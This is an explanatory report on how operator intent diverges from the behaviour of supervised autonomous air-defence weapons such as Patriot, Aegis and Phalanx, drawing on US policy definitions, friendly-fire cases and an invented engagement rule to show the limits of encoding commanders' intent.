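# Gaps between operator intent and autonomous weapon behaviour under supervised autonomy

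## Supervised weapons and what counts as an intent gap

Under supervised autonomy, a weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Most such weapons are guns and missile batteries that defend ships, bases and cities against aircraft, drones and missiles. People decide beforehand what the weapon should treat as a target, where, and under which conditions, and they enter those decisions as rules, settings and numerical limits. When an object appears on the radar, a computer applies them, often within seconds. An intent gap is a difference between what a commander or operator meant the weapon to do and what it did. For example, the weapon may fire on a friendly jet or hold fire on an incoming missile.

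Much of the evidence comes from the Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx systems. Patriot is the US Army's land-based air and missile defence system. It entered service in 1984, and several allies, including Kuwait, also operate it. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station for the crew and a group of launchers, and it can fire on aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects a large radar to the ship's computers and missiles. The crew can store rules, known as doctrine statements, that make the system propose or carry out a response when an object meets set conditions. Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own radar on the same mount. In its automatic setting, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires at close range without a new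 command for each one.

### One engagement, step by step

The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for the US Army on and off from the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) divides a Patriot engagement into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. A finer division makes it easier to tell which steps the machine performs.

The engagement begins when the radar detects an echo from something in the sky. The computer then links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and course. Tracks can be wrong, and interference between radars can produce a track where there is no object.

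The next step is classification, which means judging what kind of object the track is. The computer compares the object's motion with that of known kinds of object. A ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast, for example, while an airliner flies level and much more slowly. Identification means judging whose object it is, and it relies mainly on IFF (identification friend or foe). A device at the radar sends out a coded radio question, and a transponder, a small radio set on board the aircraft, sends back a coded answer. Military versions encrypt the exchange so that an enemy cannot easily imitate it.

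A valid IFF answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence does not confirm that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, or the questioning equipment may have failed. Crews therefore need other evidence, such as flight plans, agreed air corridors and reports from headquarters. Pilots can also check visually, which a Patriot crew in a control station on the ground cannot do. A former US fighter pilot explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that pilots first question the other aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly answer comes back, fly close enough to look.

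A person or the system must then decide whether the track is a valid target under the rules of engagement, the commander's orders on when force may be used and against what. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The operator can still abort a missile in flight, so the engagement ends at either impact or abort.

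The main argument for giving steps to the machine is that time is short. A ballistic missile falling at 1,500 metres a second covers its last 60 kilometres in 40 seconds. In that time the defenders have to finish every step above and leave the interceptor enough time to fly. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automation, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in each step. An attacker can also send more objects at once than a crew can examine one by one.

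Neither reason applies as strongly to aircraft, which fly more slowly, and friendly and civilian aircraft share the sky with hostile ones. Hawley points out that Patriot operates in lower, more cluttered airspace, where classification and identification errors are much more likely than they were for Safeguard, the 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles from which Patriot's automatic mode descends. A level of delegation that makes sense against a falling warhead may therefore be a poor choice ten minutes later, when the next track is a friendly jet returning to base.

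Delegation is also a matter of degree. In semi-automatic mode a person decides whether to fire, but only after the machine has detected, tracked and classified the object. The operator approves firing at a missile because the system has classified the object as one. Human approval therefore does not prove that a person made the judgements it depends on.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised, autonomous

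US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a reissue of a 2012 policy that specialists cite as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and fire on targets with no further action from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon has failed.

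A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Under the directive, it may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritise chosen targets, time the shot and guide the missile to the target, as long as the operator still chooses the targets. A "specific target group" must be a particular set of things, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of aircraft. Many homing missiles that need no guidance after launch count as semi-autonomous, because a person picked the target before firing and followed procedures meant to keep other objects out of the seeker's view.

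A weapon is classed as supervised if its design lets operators intervene, whether or not a particular operator has enough time or information to do so. Supervision can therefore be close to nominal in practice.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In Hawley's usage, an operator in the loop keeps key functions and makes all or most of the decisions, while an operator on the loop sets goals, monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on the directive, matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. Patriot fits this fairly well, since its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

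Hawley and the directive define "autonomous" differently. Hawley reserves the word for systems that run without human guidance and without any possibility of intervention, and so calls a highly automated but supervised system "near-autonomous". The directive classes the same system as autonomous. Writers using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether Patriot is an autonomous weapon even when they agree on all the facts about it.

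Some writers would drop the term "loop" altogether. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that it falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have, and that the emphasis should be on the human judgement that authorises force before anyone deploys the weapon. This objection is persuasive for a missile that flies out of contact with its launcher, but less so for a Patriot battery or an Aegis ship, where a crew sits at the consoles throughout and the practical question is what that crew can know and do. For these systems the loop terms remain useful shorthand, provided that nobody reads "on the loop" as a measure of the quality of supervision.

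One weapon can also move between classes. Patriot does so when its crew changes its mode, and the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, does so depending on how its users operate it. According to Just Security, the Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous when used that way. For approval purposes, the directive classifies a system with both kinds of mode as autonomous, whichever mode it is in.

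An investigator therefore learns little about an incident from the weapon's name alone, and has to know which mode the system was in, what the crew had authorised, and who or what picked the target. The official wording may also have changed since 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued that June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

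### Four links between intention and action

The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on people or things that the commander or operator never meant to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term covers only shots that are fired, but a defensive weapon can also fail to do what its commander intended by not firing. The Department of Defense allows for this elsewhere in the directive, where it explains that limiting failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. A battery that never fired would have no unintended engagements but would be useless. The intent gap is broader than unintended engagement because it includes both errors.

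A gap can start at any of four links in the chain from commander to target, and separating them helps show where it arose. The links are what the commander meant, what the commander ordered, what the crew entered into the system, and what the system did.

An intent gap can start with the commander's own intention. A commander who wants incoming missiles stopped may never have thought about a damaged friendly jet flying home fast and low with a dead transponder. If asked, the commander would immediately say that the jet must be spared, but nobody asked, so no order or system rule covers the case. Such intentions are real, but they are hard to write down because they come to mind only when something violates them.

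An order can also differ from what the commander meant. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US officer told Patriot batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order led to the destruction of a US Navy F-18. Hawley calls the directive "tantamount to an order to engage". The crews followed the order as worded, and the system acted according to its settings. One could equally blame the mode, which the officer either did not know or did not remember. Links help identify where a correction would have helped, and here a different order or a different mode would each have prevented the shot.

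A gap can arise in the crew's work of entering orders into the system. Suppose a commander orders fire on anything below 1,000 metres that approaches from the north, and an operator types 1,000 into a field that takes feet. The system now covers less than a third of the height the commander wanted, and a missile at 600 metres passes unopposed. Or suppose the order changes at noon and the crew leaves the morning's setting in place. In both examples, the order matches what the commander meant, and the weapon performs exactly as the crew set it.

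Finally, the system may not do what the entries were meant to make it do. A commander may want a rule to fire on missiles that home on radars, but following that rule can still kill a friendly crew if the computer classifies their aircraft as such a missile. This happened in 2003, when a Patriot battery's computer misclassified a British Tornado.

The same link can also fail by keeping a weapon from firing when its operators want it to. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 US soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have engaged it did not fire, although everyone in the chain of command wanted the missile stopped. US government auditors traced the failure to the way the computer kept time. It counted in tenths of a second and stored one tenth as a slightly shortened binary number, and after about 100 hours of continuous running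 the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky and found nothing, and the system dropped the track.

The idea of "meaning" a particular shot remains ambiguous. Someone who fires on a friendly aircraft, believing it is hostile, in one sense intends to hit that aircraft and in another sense does not, because they wanted to hit an enemy. If intent is defined as the general wish to strike only enemies, every case of friendly fire becomes an intent gap, including a rifleman's mistake in the dark, and the concept no longer identifies anything specific to weapons that select targets.

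A better, narrower test is whether some rule, setting or judgement inside the system contributed to the difference. Under this test, an operator who approves a shot because the screen wrongly shows a ballistic missile is a case of an intent gap, since the operator acted on the machine's description. A person who looks at an aircraft and mistakes it for another type is not. Real cases will often involve both kinds of error, and separating them depends on evidence about displays and settings that investigators do not always release.

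### A broken gun: Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla in the Northern Cape, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control. It killed nine soldiers and wounded 11 to 15 others, depending on the press report. The gun was a twin-barrelled Swiss Oerlikon, which a fire-control computer can aim. Early press reports raised the possibility of a computer fault, and writers on killer robots have long cited the accident. After an inquiry, the defence ministry attributed the accident to a mechanical failure in the gun.

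Whether this was an intent gap depends on how much weight one gives the breakage. Nobody meant the gun to fire where it did, and the difference arose at the last step, between what the crew had set and what the weapon did. The Department of Defense would include it, because its definition of failure lists malfunctions alongside human error, software errors, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. So broad a list makes practical sense because soldiers in the line of fire need protection whatever the cause, and a crew can seldom tell a broken part from a bad rule at the moment of firing.

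Still, the official account describes no error in selecting a target, such as a computer classifying the soldiers as an aircraft or a threshold set too low. A broken part could cause the same accident in a gun with no automation. Lohatla is therefore a limiting case of an intent gap. It is relevant to maintenance, to mechanical stops that limit how far a gun can swing, and to where people stand during an exercise. It is poor evidence for claims about machines that select targets, although writers have most often used it to support such claims. If the inquiry had found that the fire-control computer aimed the barrels at the soldiers, the accident would be a central example.

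### Three jets over Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning local time. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in its first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

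"Air defenses" can mean missiles on the ground or fighters in the air, and many people assumed it meant the missiles. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible and connected the loss to the then-current dispute over fully automated weapons. The article also mentioned the rival account and a fact that fits poorly with the Patriot theory: the batteries in the Gulf are there mainly to counter ballistic missiles, which look quite different from an F-15 on a sensor.

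People familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine on 3 March that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. The former fighter pilot it interviewed reasoned that if all six aircrew got out, the shots probably came from behind, from heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets. A second official said that this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace.

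An Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port on 1 March, and TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger by the Day* reported that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers the same week. Hostile aircraft over the Gulf were a real possibility, and a pilot could easily have been nervous, but that does not explain three separate missiles fired at three F-15Es, a type the former pilot thought hard to mistake for anything Iranian. It is not known whether the American transponders were on, but the former pilot thought that firing would not have been justified even if they were off.

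By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) had stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated 5 October, lists them as destroyed by friendly fire and names neither a shooter nor a cause. In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), published on a Brazilian aviation site, reported that public information had still not fully explained the misidentification. There is thus good evidence that the fighter shot down the jets, but no official finding has been published.

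If the reports about the pilot are right, the case does not appear to be an intent gap on current evidence. The pilot selected each target and fired missiles that homed on it, which the directive would class as semi-autonomous. The missiles did what the pilot intended, but the pilot was mistaken about whose aircraft these were. The assessment would change if the inquiry found that the F/A-18's equipment had labelled the F-15Es as hostile, because that classification would then have influenced the pilot's judgement.

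Even if the weapon had been a Patriot, that would not have settled whether there was an intent gap. The crew might have been in semi-automatic mode and approved the shots because of a mistaken telephone report, in which case the gap would again be absent or slight. To establish a gap, investigators would need the operating mode, the classification the system gave each track, the IFF record and the orders in force.

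The same questions are open for a more recent loss. On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes the command's preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". This could mean that the other aircraft's pilot chose the wrong target, or that the pilot chose correctly and a sensor or missile then locked onto the wrong aircraft. Only the second would be an intent gap, and the full investigation is still under way.

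## How a commander's instructions become machine rules

A commander who wants an air defence weapon to stop attackers and spare friendly forces conveys this partly through orders, which people interpret, and partly through settings, which a computer applies to every track. Someone has to translate the orders into settings. An officer can ask what an order was for if it fits a situation badly, but a computer only compares measurements with limits, so anything the translator leaves out has no effect on what the weapon does.

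### Orders and settings

Rules of engagement are the broadest kind of instruction. US forces work from a standing set that the Secretary of Defense approves, and the commander of a region or operation adds to it. The rules permit force against, for example, a "hostile act" or a show of "hostile intent". Officers can debate whether a jet diving towards a ship shows hostile intent, but a radar measures only the jet's course and rate of descent, so somebody must decide beforehand which courses and rates count as hostile intent.

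Weapons control status is an order that sets how sure a crew must be before it fires. Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under *weapons hold*, only in self-defence or on a direct order. In practice, free and tight differ in how they treat unknown tracks. If a jet has a dead transponder and there is no other evidence about whether it is friendly or hostile, a crew may fire at it under free but not under tight.

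A commander can also set different statuses for different kinds of object, such as tight for aircraft and free for ballistic missiles. Classification then determines which status applies. If the computer classes a friendly jet as a ballistic missile, the crew handles it under the permissive status, and the jet loses the protection of the stricter status for aircraft.

Geographical orders specify what a crew must protect and where it must not fire. A defended zone might surround a port or an airfield, and a no-fire sector might cover the corridor that friendly aircraft use to return. Identification criteria list the evidence that makes a track friendly, hostile or unknown. A track might count as friendly if it gives a valid IFF answer, or if it stays inside a corridor at the published height and speed. Stored rules, such as the doctrine statements in the US Navy's Aegis system, pair conditions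 like these with a response in the computer.

| Instruction | Who sets it | When | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | National authorities, then the theatre commander | Before an operation, with additions during it | Lower commanders may tighten them, but need approval to loosen them |
| Weapons control status | The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority | At any time | The same people; a lower commander may tighten it for their own units |
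| Defended zones and no-fire sectors | The theatre commander approves what to defend; an airspace authority publishes corridors and zones | In the plan, then usually in a daily order | The headquarters that issued them |
| Identification criteria | The area air defence commander | In the air defence plan | The same commander |
| Aegis doctrine statements | The ship's Aegis operators, under the captain's authority | Before deployment, and again on entering a new region | The crew, under the captain's authority |

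A headquarters can tighten a weapons control status by radio in under a minute, but a rule stored in the computer stays the same until an operator edits it or switches it off. If a crew acknowledges the new order but forgets the stored rule, the two conflict, and the computer will carry out the old rule faster than anyone can carry out the new order.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists rules of engagement, weapons control status, self-defence criteria and airspace orders among the controls on Patriot. It quotes a 1997 Army manual's statement that staffs write these controls for each theatre to reduce friendly fire. Patriot batteries in Iraq had all these controls in 2003 and still shot down two allied aircraft.

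### Aegis doctrine statements

In the military, "doctrine" normally means written guidance for people. The Navy training notes *Fighting Doctrine* describe it as a large body of publications that together explain how to fight the ship. An Aegis doctrine statement, by contrast, is a single if-then rule.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, describes the conditions such a rule can contain. They cover a track's position (range, bearing and height), its motion (speed, course, whether it is approaching, and how close it will pass), its current identity, its IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

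The system's response depends on the type of statement. In the list that Kahn and colleagues compiled from older Navy documents, an IFF statement makes the system question every track in a given area. An identification statement labels tracks as friendly, hostile or unknown. A drop-track statement removes tracks from the display if they meet the criteria for false ones, such as weather echoes. Under an Auto SM (Standard Missile) statement, the system alerts the crew to a threatening track and leaves the firing to them. Under an Auto-Special statement, it fires at any track that meets the statement's conditions unless someone stops it.

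One statement can affect another, because some rules depend on the identity that other rules assign. If an identification statement wrongly labels a jet hostile, an Auto-Special statement that requires a hostile identity will use that label without checking the evidence for it. A badly written drop-track statement can cause the opposite error by removing a real missile from the display because it matches the criteria for clutter. The crew would then have no reason to look for it.

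According to Montgomery, a crew preparing to deploy obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet and writes general and threat-specific statements. It should revise them when the ship moves to another region. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that crews on current ships similarly tune the system to the scenario they are most likely to face that day. That is sensible, but it means the settings fit unlikely events worst.

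Calabrese also said that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the start, and that how autonomously it runs depends on how much the crew trusts it. The US Navy has chosen to keep a person in the sequence. Montgomery describes two barriers to automatic firing. The crew can write statements that stop short of firing, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch physically disables the missile launchers. By custom, the captain decides whether to fire.

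Part of the reason is distrust. Operators told Montgomery that they did not fully understand how doctrine statements interact, and that radar sometimes reports objects that don't exist and misses real ones, especially near coasts. Montgomery names only one interviewee, a former air defence instructor, so the paper is better evidence that this distrust exists than of how common it is. Still, the number of possible interactions gives operators some grounds for worry. Twenty active statements form 190 pairs, and checking each statement separately does not show how any pair interacts. The Navy keeps the radar's error rate secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the distrust is proportionate.

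### The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot

Kahn and colleagues compared Aegis and Patriot because the two do nearly the same things, from identifying tracks to firing under supervision. The services that own them have chosen opposite ways to use these functions.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time for a decision. Critics of the Army's training said it relied on rote drills, and they wanted more practice in judgement. Kahn and colleagues argue that the force became inclined to react quickly and trust the system, which led some operators in 2003 to approve engagements of wrongly identified tracks even in semi-automatic mode.

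The Navy gave the crew a larger role. Several qualified sailors work on identifying an air track, and they can do so manually even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not respond. If time was short and no correct answer came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. This is also an if-then rule, although sailors apply it themselves, and it would label a friendly jet with a dead transponder an enemy just as the same rule in software would.

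Montgomery attributes the contrast to mission and custom. A Patriot crew, often junior, defends a fixed place against a fairly narrow set of threats. An Aegis ship may face almost any threat from any direction, often in peacetime, when a mistaken shot could start a war, and the captain is answerable for it under naval law and tradition. Montgomery nevertheless thinks the Navy's caution has become dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea whose crew has set Aegis to wait for permission to fire. The crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact of supersonic missiles, which is a realistic interval for such weapons.

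The comparison suggests that the same functions can produce very different behaviour depending on who may switch them on and what the crew has learned to expect. It cannot show which service's approach is safer, because the accidents are few and the two systems operated in different airspace. Kahn and colleagues themselves note that the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes misread good data in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In December 2024, the month after their study came out, another Aegis cruiser fired on friendly jets over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's missiles destroyed one F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second.

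### An invented rule for sea-skimming missiles

The difficulty of translation is easiest to see in a small example, in which the order, the rule and all the numbers are invented. A commander orders a ship's crew to "defend the ship against sea-skimming missiles, spare friendly aircraft". A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves so that the ship's radar sees it late, here at about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second it needs 83 seconds to cover that distance. An operator writes the following rule:

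```
IF    speed is above 200 m/s
AND   height is below 50 m
AND   the course will pass within 2 km of the ship
AND   the track has given no valid friendly IFF answer
THEN  fire unless the operator halts the engagement
```

The rule looks reasonable. The operator has defined "sea-skimming missile" by three numbers and "friendly aircraft" as anything that answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which is the closest thing the system can measure.

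Suppose ground fire has damaged a friendly fighter and knocked out its radio and transponder. The pilot flies home at 230 metres a second, 40 metres above the sea to avoid enemy radar, and heads straight for an aircraft carrier behind the ship. The jet meets every condition, so the system fires on an aircraft the commander said to spare.

An enemy missile cruises at 80 metres and drops to 5 metres only for its last 9 kilometres. At 80 metres, it is high enough for the radar to detect it from about 50 kilometres away, but the height condition excludes it until 30 seconds before impact. A second missile has a small engine and flies at 180 metres a second all the way, so it never satisfies the rule, and the rule never triggers a shot before the missile reaches the ship.

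The operator can repair each of these faults, at a price.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the height limit to 20 m | Spares the damaged jet | Radar measures height poorly close to the sea, so a missile at 10 m may register at 25 m and escape |
| Add a no-fire corridor leading to the carrier | Spares the jet, if the pilot can find the corridor and stay in it | A missile that comes down the corridor meets no fire |
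| Raise the height limit to 100 m | Covers the high-cruising missile from first detection | Also covers friendly jets on low patrol whose transponders have failed |
| Lower the speed limit to 150 m/s | Covers the slow missile | Also covers slower friendly aircraft, such as a patrol plane low over the water |
| Propose the shot and wait for approval | Lets a person recognise the jet | An operator who takes 20 seconds lets a 300 m/s missile come 6 km closer |

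Protecting the jet means narrowing the rule or slowing it down, and catching the missiles means widening it. An operator can choose a better compromise between the two, but adjusting the limits will not help if a missile flies just as the jet does. The rule is a function *f*(*x*) of a track's four measurements, *x* = (speed, height, course, IFF answer), and it returns "fire" or "do not fire". If *x* is the same for the jet and the missile, *f*(*x*) is the same too, whatever limits the operator sets.

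Telling them apart requires another kind of evidence. Many anti-ship missiles, for instance, search for their target with a small radar whose signals a ship can detect. In the comparison by Kahn and colleagues, Aegis operators who identify a track by hand consider its electronic emissions, while the automatic identification statement uses only location, speed, course and IFF. The operator may therefore have evidence that the rule doesn't use. Adding emissions to the rule would help against missiles that transmit, but not against those that home on heat without transmitting.

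### Phalanx fires at chaff, 1991

Phalanx is a good test because its task, stopping fast objects close to the ship, is so narrow. In two well-known accidents, the gun seems to have followed its criteria exactly and hit the wrong target, though the records support this reading better in one case than in the other.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the US battleship Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips meant to decoy incoming missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx fired a short burst at the chaff, and by one officer's estimate four rounds hit the battleship. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

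The official account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, confirms that the gun was in automatic mode but says it "malfunctioned", "for some reason". This counts against the popular version, in which the gun worked perfectly and the criteria were at fault. However, the account is limited evidence of a malfunction, because the Pentagon compiled it while tracing people's exposure to depleted uranium ammunition, and it identifies no broken part.

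The accounts also disagree about timing. GulfLINK places the burst during a real attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, during a false alarm. In that account, another British ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a missile, the Missouri fired chaff, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff. The War Zone reports that the Jarrett's Phalanx did not fire during the real attack because the missile was out of range.

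It is therefore unclear whether the gun followed its criteria. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a gun set to select fast, approaching objects should ignore it. But a radar that follows the brightest part of a spreading chaff cloud may compute a movement that no solid object is making, and this false track could meet the criteria. Telling this apart from a fault would require the gun's settings and recorded track.

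Either way, the Missouri was damaged because a rule that describes the target does not account for what lies behind it. If a real missile had flown between the two ships, the same burst could have hit the battleship, and the engagement would have counted as correct. A no-fire sector covering the Missouri would have prevented the hits, but it would also have stopped the Jarrett's gun from engaging a missile arriving from that side.

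### Phalanx and the towed target, 1996

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft towed a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri so that the ship could practise with its Phalanx. The gun shot down the aircraft. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up.

*Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), an early Associated Press report in The Virginian-Pilot, quoted a Japanese navy official who suspected a mechanical problem. *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), also in The Virginian-Pilot, reports that Japan's Defense Agency investigated and instead found that the gunnery officer ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake.

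The timing depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two navies disagreed about. Newdick (2021), in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, gives the American figure as about 2.5 miles and the Japanese figure as 100 metres, with the aircraft flying at 340 knots. At that speed, the target would follow the aircraft by 23 seconds on the longer cable and by about 0.6 seconds on the shorter one. The finding that the officer ordered fire too early makes more sense with the longer cable, because the shorter one would have left almost no safe moment to give the order.

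The gun probably followed its criteria. The investigators did not blame a malfunction, and a large metal aircraft coming towards the ship fits the description of a target at least as well as the small object behind it. Everyone on board intended the gun to shoot the object and not the aircraft, but that distinction existed only in the exercise plan and in the timing of one officer's order. When the officer gave the order early, nothing in the gun's settings protected the aircraft. The case meets the test for an intent gap, although the investigators were also right to call it human error.

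### How much intent a rule can hold

One can argue from such cases that no finite rule will capture all of a commander's intent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the general point in the 1950s with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its author may never have thought about roller skates or toy cars. People settle such cases by asking what the rule is for. An encoded rule gives an immediate answer based only on the measurements its author included. Adding exceptions helps only with cases that somebody has foreseen, and each exception has unforeseen cases of its own.

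The problem is harder with weapons than with parks, because an enemy looks for gaps in the rules. If a missile designer learns that a navy's rules apply only to objects moving at 200 metres a second or faster, they have a reason to build a slower missile. More careful drafting reduces errors in translating instructions into rules. For example, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* is a project to write mission orders in a structured form that both people and robots can read and check. This should catch errors such as entering feet instead of metres, but it cannot supply an intention that the commander never stated.

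A rule arguably needs to cover only what the weapon can encounter where and when it operates. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes a similar argument in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He gives the example of CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. The rule was crude, but the mine could encounter almost nothing for which it would be wrong.

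Work contrasts it with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger search areas or longer missions. As a rough estimate, if objects that the rule would misjudge turn up at a rate *r* per square mile per hour, a weapon that watches an area *A* for a time *T* will meet about *r* × *A* × *T* of them. Doubling both the area and the time quadruples the number.

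The formula also exposes a weakness in the usual reply. CAPTOR was safe because *r* was close to zero, even though a mine may wait for months. Phalanx covers a small area for a few seconds at a time, yet the Jarrett's gun had a friendly battleship in its line of fire, and the Yugiri's had a friendly aircraft in front of its target. Limits on place and time keep the remainder small only if the commander can also keep friendly forces and civilians out of the space those limits leave.

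Work is too generous when he writes that weapons with autonomous functions have proved safe and reliable in combat for eight decades, a record that includes Patriot's in 2003. He does note that a quick return to human control matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Friendly aircraft were always present over Iraq. Montgomery, citing the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reports that in the first 30 days of the war Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

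## Operating modes and mode errors

With that many friendly aircraft in the area, the effect of a stored rule depends on the weapon's operating mode. When a track matches the rule, the mode determines whether the weapon launches a missile or prompts the operator for a decision.

The modes are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. In manual mode, the system neither proposes a shot nor fires, because a person has to find the target, aim and fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes a shot and waits for the operator, while in automatic mode it fires.

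The same lapse can therefore lead to opposite errors. If an operator looks away for 20 seconds, an incoming missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system may shoot down a friendly jet. The commander's choice of mode determines which of these errors a tired crew is more likely to make.

Researchers who study supervision call the semi-automatic arrangement *management by consent* and the automatic one *management by exception*. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, applied these terms to Patriot's two modes. Management by consent requires the operator to actively approve an engagement, while management by exception treats silence as approval. In the automatic mode, the computer therefore cannot distinguish an officer who has checked the track and agrees from one who is distracted by a phone call.

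### Mode error

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a textbook on human error, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one configuration of a device while the device is in another. The chapter treats this as a breakdown between person and machine, not simply as human error. A mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

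Much of the research on mode errors comes from airline cockpits, where computers took over more of the flying in the 1980s and 1990s. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 people. A leading explanation is that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, about 800 feet a minute at their speed, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, in which the digits 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute.

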